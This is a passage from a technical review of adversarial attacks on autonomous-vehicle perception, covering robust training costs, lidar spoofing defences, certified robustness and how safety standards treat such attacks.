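The ImageNet record is higher. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% robust accuracy at the usual ImageNet limit, with larger models and computer-generated training images. In 2018, the best-known adversarially trained model had 44% robust accuracy and 87.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both figures have improved considerably since.

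How much clean accuracy robust models lose depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 94.8%, 1.1 points above the top robust model, but the ordinary model is a smaller network trained without extra images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. That is 1 error in 200 images, compared with about 1 in 16 for the top robust model.

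Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include both old and new models, and some of the ordinary scores come from different training procedures. Even so, of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, only two were more accurate than their match, both by less than half a point.

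Robust accuracy is also less certain than clean accuracy, because a better attack can lower it. Bunzel lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, which would rank it first, but RobustBench lowered its score to 73.10% after a stronger attack. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Mixing the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one can recover some clean accuracy. One RobustBench entry that does this reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the top robust model's, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

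### What more computing power would achieve

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also found diminishing gains from more data and longer training in models whose robustness can be proved mathematically.

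Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ calculations. Reaching 90% would take roughly 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available in 2024.

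This prediction extends far beyond the data and assumes that training methods stay much the same. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing a better balance of model size and data. Their forecast is good evidence that bigger versions of the 2024 models would not be enough, but weak evidence about what a new method could do.

### What robust training costs in driving

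Detecting objects for driving is harder than classifying images, because a detector must find many objects and locate each one correctly. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two adversarially trained image detectors with RobustDet, which uses different weights depending on whether an image appears to be attacked. RobustDet scored higher than the other two on both clean and attacked images, but its mean average precision (mAP) was at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

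*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) retested earlier methods for making object detectors robust and concluded that they gave "a false sense of security". It obtained much better results by starting from a backbone (the part of a detector that extracts image features) that had already undergone adversarial training. Part of the difficulty therefore came from how researchers had trained the detectors, not from the detection task itself.

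For lidar, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) found that simple defences such as flipping the point cloud do little against an attacker who knows about them. It proposes a form of adversarial training that tries to balance accuracy and robustness. According to *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), recent lidar detectors are much more accurate on clean data than older ones, but coordinated changes to the points still defeat them.

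A defence that repairs the data may avoid reducing accuracy. *APC* (2026) moves suspicious points back towards an object's surface and fills in gaps before a network classifies the object. On one of two datasets, its accuracy on unattacked data was higher than that of the undefended network. However, each object had already been separated from its surroundings, which makes the task much easier than finding cars in a street.

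The clearest measurements of lost accuracy come from visual place recognition, in which a vehicle locates itself by matching its camera image to stored street photographs. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial training with a gentler method, ARAFT, on two existing models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. The table shows the best robust score (the percentage of attacked images for which the model's first match was correct) within each limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on clean, unattacked images.

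| Clean accuracy the model may lose | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 47.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

Plain training eventually produced the most robust models, but they became more robust than ARAFT's only after losing at least 13 points of clean accuracy. Much of the accuracy lost at moderate levels of robustness was therefore due to the training method.

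Whether even ARAFT's price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If training costs L points of clean accuracy and gains G points of robust accuracy, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

L/(L + G).

For SuperVLAD with ARAFT, L is 4.6 and G is 47.3, so about 9% of the images would have to be attacked. Few vehicles are likely to face anything close to that. But if an error caused by an attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 1 image in 10,000.

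These studies cover one type of sensor at a time. For a detector that fuses camera and lidar data, the designer must decide whether the simulated attacker can change data from one sensor or both, and by how much for each. Training only against camera attacks could teach the network to rely on lidar. The detector might then resist a printed patch better but get less help from the cameras when lidar fails, and that help was the main benefit of fusion in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. A clean score measured with both sensors working would not show that loss.

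### Distant pedestrians and low contrast

For some objects, a detector cannot be both accurate and robust. Suppose a pedestrian's brightness differs from the background by less than 16/255 at every pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can then turn the image with the pedestrian and the same image without one into an identical picture halfway between them. A detector that is robust to such changes must give the same answer for both images, so however much data or computing power it has, it either misses the pedestrian or reports one on an empty road.

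Fog makes such cases common. If visibility is V, meaning the distance at which contrast falls to about 5% of its original value, the contrast at distance d is roughly

C = C₀·e^(−3d/V).

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing differs from the background by half the brightness range in clear air, and visibility is 100 metres. The difference falls below 16/255 at about 69 metres. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs about 69 metres from 110 km/h. With an attack limit of 4/255, the conflict begins at about 92 metres, so a designer who demands less robustness can keep more range.

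Distance can have a similar effect without fog. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bicycle tube 3 centimetres thick covers only 0.6 of a pixel at 50 metres, so it blends with the background. Robust training could therefore lower the average score only slightly while harming detection of faint, distant objects more. Measuring accuracy separately by distance and contrast would show whether this happens.

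This conflict comes from requiring robustness to an attacker who can change every pixel, which normally takes access to the data inside the vehicle. A designer who thinks such access is unlikely could defend against printed patches instead, and the calculation above would not apply.

### Does robustness to one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *SABER* (2025) tested this on BEVDet, a 3D detector that uses only cameras. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with attacked images, whose pixel values were changed by at most 8/255, and trained it for two more passes through the data. They then added to the scenes a 3D object designed to fool the original detector, and it still fooled the retrained one. This was light training, so a more thorough defence might have done better. But the object can change its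 part of the image by far more than the 8/255 limit used in training.

Designers can train detectors on patches directly. *IPG* (2025) trained a detector on equal numbers of clean and patched images to protect its accuracy on clean ones, and the detector scored very well on the patches used in training. The researchers also tested it on patches it had not seen, which better indicates how it would handle a new attack. For cars seen from the air, *ARMOR* (2026) measures average precision as well as the detector's confidence in real cars. Confidence alone would be misleading, because a detector could resist every hiding attack by reporting cars everywhere.

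Robust models can also fail on images that people find easy. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures necessarily matched people's choices about half the time on average, because each choice agreed with exactly one model in the pair. More informatively, 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

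Training helps less against a spoofed signal. If a laser injects false lidar points that exactly match those from a real car, a detector that uses only that scan cannot tell the real car from the fake one, so it must report both or neither. If a laser instead scatters the points from a real pedestrian, retraining the network cannot recover the lost shape.

Fog also changes an image by more than the usual training limit. When it halves the contrast of the pedestrian in dark clothing, the brightness difference changes by a quarter of the full range, or about 64/255. That is eight times the 8/255 limit used on CIFAR-10, so good robust accuracy at that limit is no evidence that a detector will work in fog.

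## Can deception be detected or ruled out while the vehicle is moving?

Software can detect many known attacks while a vehicle is moving, but an attacker who knows how the detection works can often evade it. Mathematical proofs can rule out deception only within narrow limits, and most take too much computation to run on live sensor data. Changes to the sensors can stop some false signals before they reach the detector, though the newest designs are still prototypes.

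### Comparing two sensors

A consistency check tests whether readings from different sensors, or from successive moments, agree with each other and with physics. The simplest version compares two readings of the same quantity and raises an alarm if they differ by more than ordinary errors would explain.

In the earlier example, a camera measures a car's distance as 52 metres and a radar measures it as 48, and the gap between the two has a standard deviation of about 4.1 metres. A three-sigma test accepts any gap up to three standard deviations, which is 12.4 metres here.

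| Radar reading | Gap from camera | Result | Fused distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 m (true) | 4 m | Accepted | 48.2 m |
| 60 m (false) | 8 m | Accepted | 59.5 m |
| 64 m (false) | 12 m | Accepted | 63.3 m |
| 70 m (false) | 18 m | Rejected | None |

An attacker who knows the limit can choose 64 metres and move the estimate by 15 metres without an alarm. Tightening the test to two standard deviations would still let the reading of 60 metres through. It would also raise the false-alarm rate from 0.27% of comparisons to 4.6%, if the errors follow a normal distribution. At ten comparisons a second, even 0.27% means about 97 false alarms an hour for one object.

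If the errors were independent, averaging the gap over ten readings would shrink the limit to 3.9 metres, and the software would catch the reading of 60 metres. But a network that gets a car's distance wrong in one image usually gets it wrong in the next. A camera that consistently read 4 metres too far would set off the alarm with no attacker present.

### Occlusion and shadows

Physical rules can expose a false object even with only one sensor. For example, a nearby car should return few lidar points only if something partly hides it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that lidar detectors don't apply this rule. The detectors learn from partly hidden cars to accept sparse clusters, so they also accept 60 false points as a car 5 to 8 metres ahead with nothing in front of it, where a real car would return about 2,000. This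 attack succeeded about 80% of the time against three detectors.

Their defence, CARLO, relies on the fact that a laser beam cannot pass through a car. It works in two steps:

1. For each detected box, the software counts how many of the lidar points in that direction lie behind the box. This takes about 5 milliseconds and settles the clear cases.
2. For the uncertain ones, it divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and calculates what share of them the beams passed through. This takes about 100 milliseconds.

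CARLO takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. It cut the attack's mean success rate to 5.5% and detected about 95% of the false cars, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. Sun and colleagues also tried to evade CARLO by shrinking the false car's box so that less empty space showed inside, but this attack failed.

Hallyburton and colleagues report that nearly all their frustum attacks, which place false points in line with a real car, passed CARLO. A real car blocks most beams from reaching the space behind it, so few can pass through a false car placed there. CARLO's tests also assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 into the same model of lidar. With that many, an attacker could in principle make every beam aimed at the false car appear to end on its surface, and CARLO would not detect it.

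*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) uses the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in a lidar point cloud. The software traces rays from the lidar past each detected object to find where this shadow should be, then checks whether the region is empty. If it isn't, a second model determines whether the object is false or an attacker has put false points into a real object's shadow. Hallyburton and colleagues found that Shadow-Catcher was poor at both detecting the frustum attack and recognising normal objects as genuine.

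Shadows can also reveal hidden objects. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search for empty regions, then locate whatever causes them. This should help against an oddly shaped object that the detector misses but the lidar still measures. But a laser that scatters points to random distances would probably also fill in the shadow.

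### Checking movement over time

False objects often move implausibly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses earlier motion to predict which objects the next lidar scan should contain, then compares the prediction with the detector's output. A false car that appears suddenly fails the comparison, but a real car emerging from behind a lorry might fail it too.

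The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simpler rules, for example that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive images, or that its label should change only in plausible ways. These checks can be useful even if nobody attacks the car. In Tempe, the system kept switching between "vehicle" and "unknown" for more than a second, and a rule about labels would probably have raised an alarm.

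Man and colleagues developed PercepGuard, which checks an object's label against its movement. A neural network classifies the object as a car or a pedestrian using only how its bounding box moves and changes size. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars register as pedestrians. It achieved an F1 score of 0.781, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, PercepGuard missed about 22% of the attacks, and about 22% of its alarms were false.

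It also detected most of the plain umbrella attacks on drones that Xie and colleagues tested, with few false alarms. They point out that their recordings followed a single person, an easier case than a busy street.

PercepGuard almost never detects an attack that doesn't change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts a car's bounding box slightly, so that the software predicts the wrong path. The object is still labelled as a car and still moves like one. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

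Consistency checks are better suited to detecting false signals than to detecting printed patterns. *AD²* trains a classifier to look for contradictions between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images. A digital change to one camera's data may well create such a contradiction. But a sticker on a sign is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every image, and only the label the perception system gives the sign is wrong.

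### Lidar pulses that are harder to imitate

Software checks can reject a false point but cannot restore the real echo it replaced. Lidar designers have therefore tried to make the sensor recognise its own light. Some commercial lidars already use pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between paired pulses, but it did not stop Sato, Suzuki and colleagues from hiding a pedestrian on a test track.

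Timing is a weak way to authenticate pulses because an attacker who floods the sensor with them will match many gaps by luck. If the flood contains 50 pairs of pulses during one measurement, and each pair has a 5% chance of matching the gap closely enough, at least one will match 92% of the time.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a chip design from October 2026 that adds a second password. For each measurement, the lidar randomly chooses both the gap Δt between two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts an echo with gap Δt′ and ratio r′ only if

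|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey as long as the receiver is not saturated. If each false pair in the example above also had only a 10% chance of matching the ratio, the probability that at least one passed would fall from 92% to 22%.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack destroyed every measurement when the new check was off, but 73% were correct when it was on. The researchers scanned the scene twice with the laser at different strengths and applied the ratio check to the recordings afterwards, as the prototype did not yet do this live. They tested only one attack, flooding, and acknowledge that a different defence would be needed against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses. A relayed pair of pulses would have the correct gap and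 ratio.

Another type of lidar, which sends continuous light of varying frequency, resists false pulses better by design, but Nonaka and colleagues say it is too complex and expensive for most cars.

### Recovering a jammed point cloud

A flood of false pulses turns the point cloud into noise, but the real echoes still reach the lidar. For each direction, the sensor records how the strength of the returning light changes over time, calculates the distance from the timing of the strongest peak and discards the rest. During an attack, the strongest peak is usually false, and the real echo is a weaker peak in the discarded data.

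*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSAR-Net, a network that searches full-waveform lidar data for the real echo. Modern lidars measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so the same pattern of false pulses reaches all the receivers together, while real echoes arrive at different times from different objects. The network marks the pulses that look like the attacker's. The software then removes them and looks for the strongest remaining peak.

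Simply subtracting the average signal does not work well. In simulated attacks based on nuScenes, with five directions measured at once, subtraction placed 38% of the points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with 86% for PULSAR-Net and 3% with no defence.

The researchers then attacked a lidar they had developed with a major supplier. PULSAR-Net, trained only on simulated attacks, let a detector find 92% of the hidden vehicles when the scene was static and 73% when vehicles were driving at up to 30.5 km/h. On an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card, it processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving. Most lidars do not give other software access to the full signal, so carmakers could not add PULSAR-Net through a software update alone. The physical tests used an existing attack that was not designed to make false pulses resemble real echoes.

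### Proving that no small change can succeed

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. Even an attacker who knows everything about the model would have to exceed that limit to change the output.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable method. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median confidence score. A small deliberate change makes little difference to a large collection of noisy copies. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation σ, and that an attacker's change has total size s, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. The median under attack then cannot be lower than the score that originally stood at position

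q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − s/σ)

in the ranking from lowest to highest, where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If s equals σ, q′ is 0.16. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies score above the detector's threshold, no change of that size can hide the object.

The limit allows only very small changes across a whole image. For a colour image of 64 by 87 pixels and σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of size σ spread evenly over the image alters each value by about half of one grey level. A change of 8/255 everywhere, the usual limit in adversarial training, would be 16 times as large, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

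### Certified defences against patches

A printed patch changes a few pixels completely, so researchers protect against it differently. PatchCleanser masks part of the image at enough different positions that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. If the classifier gives the correct answer with every pair of masks, no single patch up to the stated size can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it.

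This needs a classifier that still works when part of the image is missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained two networks on masked pictures of signs. The table compares them with ordinary networks under the same defence, for a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

| Network | Guaranteed correct, ordinary training | Guaranteed correct, masked training | Clean accuracy lost |
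|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | 1.7% | 53.5% | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 2.4 points |

The improvement is large, but the printed bars that fooled newer sign classifiers covered about 19% of the sign, far outside this guarantee. The method also runs the network 666 times per image, the number needed to apply 36 masks singly and in every pair. A camera taking 30 images a second would require nearly 20,000 runs a second for one sign.

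Object detectors are harder to protect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that the computation required by ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, grows exponentially with the number of patches. Two defences without guarantees, PAD and NutNet, did better than the certified ones in its tests, keeping average precision above 80% with one to three patches. A designer may reasonably prefer them, but a new attack could defeat them.

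### Guarantees for camera and lidar together

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended randomised smoothing to detectors that fuse camera and lidar, with a separate noise level for each sensor. They certified the detectors against an attacker who turns a car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way, or places it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres ahead, rather than one who makes small changes to pixels. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which they could guarantee that the system would detect the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, or that the predicted box would overlap the true one by at least half.

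| System | Sensors | Turned: detected | Turned: located | Moved: detected | Moved: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four systems found the car in every ordinary scene, so normal accuracy did not reveal these differences. Only CLOCs, a late-fusion design, had guarantees of all four kinds. FocalsConv would always detect a turned car but had no guarantee about where it placed the car. A zero means there is no proof, not that the system always fails. At the worst angle tested, the smoothed version of SECOND still located the car well in 55% of the scenes.

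For the turned car, Huang and colleagues divided the range of angles into 600 steps of a tenth of a degree and ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each step. At 30 runs a second, one scene would take more than five and a half hours. They intend this work to be done before deployment, when nobody knows exactly which scenes the car will meet. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and depends on an assumption about how images change within each step, which the researchers checked by experiment but did not prove.

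*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels, by any amount, in both a camera image and a lidar depth image. The software takes a small random sample of pixels from each image and uses them to decide which parts of the scene are road. It does this 100 times and combines the results by vote. If the attacker changes only a few pixels, most samples contain none of the changed ones.

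In their road test, each sample kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels out of 465,750 in each image. If the attacker changes r pixels in both images, the share of samples that avoid them all is about

e^(−10,000·r/465,750).

The proof requires this share to be at least half even when the votes are unanimous, so it cannot cover more than about 32 changed pixels in each image, which is less than a patch of 6 by 6 pixels. At ten frames a second, the method would also need 1,000 runs a second.

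Wang, Fu and colleagues also tested the method on recognising emotions from video and sound. With eight frames altered in both the video and the sound, it guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the clips, while an older method designed for one type of data guaranteed none. Treating each sensor separately clearly helps, but neither result comes close to guaranteeing correct answers when there is a sticker on a road sign.

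### What should a vehicle do after an alarm?

A vehicle can keep moving by ignoring the suspect sensor. Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the direction and speed calculated from lidar with those from the motion sensors. In simulation, it detected 97% of the errors caused by false lidar points, and 96% of its alarms were correct. After an alarm, the vehicle stops using lidar to calculate its position and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. This works only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the calculated position off by 0.29 metres after about eight seconds, which may be enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road. Also using readings from the wheels would extend this time.

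*SARFusion* (2026) detects objects using camera, lidar or fused data, choosing among them for each object based on estimates of how reliable the sensors are across the scene and at that spot. A car could then ignore a blinded camera for one pedestrian and still use it for another. But SARFusion was designed for bad weather and failing sensors, and an attacker might make the good sensor look like the bad one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar switch and suggests comparing data from successive moments if two sensors disagree and neither is obviously wrong. It leaves open how reliably software can choose the right sensor and how much delay the checks would add.

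A car can also discard individual detections, as CARLO does. Sun and colleagues say that CARLO's mistakes should not affect immediate driving, because every real car it wrongly flagged was at least 40 metres away. That is reasonable in a city but not on a motorway, because a car that can stop from 60 km/h in 20 metres needs about 67 metres to stop from 110 km/h.

Slowing down is a safer response to a doubtful alarm. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the same car needs only 5 metres from 30 km/h. Driving slower also gives the software time to collect more evidence. Stopping makes sense if the remaining sensors cannot support even slow driving, but a sudden stop can cause a crash, and a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard.

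### Why most alarms would be false

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real, and accuracy figures from attack experiments are misleading about this. In CARLO's tests, 99.5% of alarms were correct, but the researchers had deliberately added many false cars to the data. If the data contained equal numbers of false and real cars, detecting 95% of the false ones with 99.5% of alarms correct would mean wrongly flagging about 0.48% of the real ones.

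Now suppose that only one detected car in a million is false. Among a million cars, the check would detect the false one 95% of the time and wrongly flag about 4,800 real ones. Only about 1 alarm in 5,000 would be genuine. In general,

share of alarms that are genuine = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f),

where a is the share of cars that are false, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be genuine, f would have to fall to about one in a million. Raising d from 95% to 100% would make almost no difference.

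Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but waiting for the extra scans uses up braking distance. If errors were independent from scan to scan, the false-alarm rate would drop from 0.48% to about 1 in 9 million, and the check would still detect 86% of the false cars. The real improvement would be smaller, because a distant car that triggers a false alarm in one scan will often trigger another in the next.

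### Attacks that aim to make the car stop

If a car stops whenever it detects an attack, an attacker can stop it by triggering the detection. Creating a convincing false car takes precise timing, but a crude burst of laser light may be enough to set off a consistency alarm. Sun and colleagues warn that a false car close ahead could make a fast-moving vehicle brake hard enough to injure its passengers, or keep a vehicle waiting at traffic lights from moving off. A rule that always stops the car would allow both, even when the software correctly identified the obstacle as false.

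Designers can make this kind of attack less attractive by matching the response to the danger. The vehicle can discard an object when other sensors clearly show an empty road, slow down when they do not, and brake hard only when more than one sensor supports the obstacle. Causing an emergency stop would require deceiving several sensors at once. An attacker could still slow traffic, for example by aiming a roadside laser at one car after another.

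## How do safety engineers and regulators deal with perception that can fail?

Safety engineers assume that perception will sometimes fail. They look for the ways it can fail, try to make the dangerous failures rare, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators decide what evidence a manufacturer needs and who checks it. Both usually treat accidents as a safety problem and attacks as a cybersecurity problem. An attack that uses only a printed pattern does not fit neatly into either category.

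### What the main standards cover

Five standards matter most for perception in road vehicles.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Errors made by AI components |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle |
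| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, 2021 | Cybersecurity |

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards that a fault could create. They rate each one by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Failing to detect pedestrians would probably be rated D in a driverless taxi, since nobody is at the wheel. For level D, the standard recommends that random hardware failures cause danger less than once in 100 million hours. That target applies to a camera chip burning out, but not to detection software missing a person when the camera works.

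ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, because their performance is limited or people misuse them in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose such a weakness, for example low sun shining into a camera. They redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with the conditions they know about, and test widely to find others. The Uber crash in Tempe, in which no sensor had a fault, is a good example of the kind of danger the standard covers.

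ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses dangerous behaviour that results from inadequate outputs by AI components. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that a learned system poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026.

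UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument should address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum performance.

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 work out how someone could attack each part of the vehicle's electronics, then rate the possible damage and how feasible the attack would be. One method bases feasibility on the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

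### Where does a sticker on a stop sign belong?

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and a car reads it as a speed limit sign. ISO 26262 does not apply, because every component works. ISO 21448 covers signs that are dirty, faded or half hidden by leaves, and a sticker placed at random by a child would count as the same kind of problem. But it leaves deliberate attacks on security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434, which covers the vehicle's electronics, and this attacker has altered only a city's sign, without entering any network or changing any software. A safety team can reasonably refer the problem to a security team that considers it a weakness in perception.

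The security team can include the attack in its analysis. On the factors usually used to rate feasibility, the attack needs little equipment and access is easy, but designing the pattern takes expertise and some knowledge of the model. The tests in which only 2 of 30 combinations fooled a production car would justify a fairly low feasibility rating. That rating could rise suddenly if someone published a pattern that works on a popular car, because other attackers would then need only a printer.

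ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering the adversarial sticker, because it addresses inadequate network outputs whatever their cause. UL 4600 can also help, because it calls for a single safety argument about the whole vehicle, which makes it harder for two teams to leave the same problem to each other.

None of the five standards sets a robustness threshold, such as a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate. A 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on metrics, measurements and threshold design, but developers have to choose and defend the numbers.

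A universal limit on how often attacks may succeed would be hard to write. Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware failures, but an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's limits and skill. A classifier with 74% robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255 might still misread every sign that has a well-designed sticker. A rule that at most 1% of attacks may succeed would need to specify the attacks to be meaningful.

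### A safety case for detecting pedestrians at night

Suppose a company wants to operate a driverless taxi at night. The invented numbers below illustrate how the parts of a safety case depend on each other.

**Claim.** When a pedestrian is in the taxi's path and visible from 35 metres, the taxi detects the person by that distance in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. The 35 metres is based on the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a taxi that takes half a second to react travels 7 metres before it brakes, then needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road or 19 on a wet one, a total of 21 or 26 metres. The company needs a separate argument for people who step out from behind parked cars, probably based on driving more slowly past the cars.

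The **operational design domain** is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here, that means mapped city streets with street lighting, a speed limit of 50 km/h, and visibility of at least 100 metres. If fog comes down, the taxi has to detect it, slow down and stop somewhere safe.

The list of known triggering conditions includes dark clothing, headlight glare, reflections from a wet road, dirt on a sensor, a person crouching or lying down, and a person pushing a bicycle. For each condition, the company shows either that detection still works or that the taxi takes precautions.

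The taxi has two redundant channels for detecting pedestrians and brakes if either one detects someone. The lidar channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the channel that combines a camera and radar misses 1 in 200. If these misses were independent, both channels would miss the same person once in 200,000 encounters. The company estimates that shared causes add 1 joint miss in 20,000, which brings the combined rate to about 1 in 18,000, somewhat below the claimed rate.

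To support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a company needs to test about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 47,000 with one miss. Thirty images of the same pedestrian count as one encounter. Simulated encounters count only if the company can show that the simulator reproduces what the sensors would measure.

**Monitoring.** Once the taxis are in service, the company counts how often one channel detects a pedestrian and the other does not. If the lidar channel turns out to miss 1 person in 300, the company has to update the numbers in its redundancy argument.

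**Remaining risk.** In a million encounters a year, the claim allows 100 late detections. Not all of them would cause a crash, because a taxi that detects someone at 25 metres can still stop on a dry road, though not on a wet one. The company has to argue that the remaining harm is acceptable, for example by comparing it with the harm that careful human drivers cause.

An adversarial example weakens most of these steps.

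| Step | Weakened? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | The rate is an average over ordinary encounters, while an attack may succeed every time |
| Stopping distance | No | It depends on speed, reaction time and brakes |
| Operational design domain | Yes | A printed pattern can appear on a permitted street in permitted weather |
| Triggering conditions | Yes | An attacker looks for a condition that is not on the list |
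| Sensor redundancy | Yes | One object may mislead both channels, or a laser may disable one |
| Tests | Yes | 30,000 ordinary encounters may include no attack |
| Monitoring | Partly | The channels disagree if an attack deceives one of them, but not if it deceives both |
| Remaining risk | Yes | Nobody can estimate the number of attacks from past driving |

A roadside laser that hides pedestrians from lidar would leave only the camera and radar channel. The miss rate would rise from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 200, which is 90 times as high, even though the laser did not touch the other sensors. An object that misled both channels would be worse. If a share a of encounters involved an attack that succeeded with probability s, and the ordinary miss rate were p, then

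overall miss rate = (1 − a)·p + a·s.

If a perception system misses 1 in 10,000 encounters without an attack, and attacks succeed 90% of the time, attacks in only 1 encounter in 9,000 would double the miss rate. A company can measure the miss rate without attacks and estimate the attack success rate by experiment, but how often attacks happen depends on what other people decide to do.

The company could add a second claim about attacks, for example that an attacker with printed materials, a month to prepare and no access to the taxi's software cannot hide a pedestrian from both channels. That claim needs different evidence, and its wording makes clear which attackers it does not cover.

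### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

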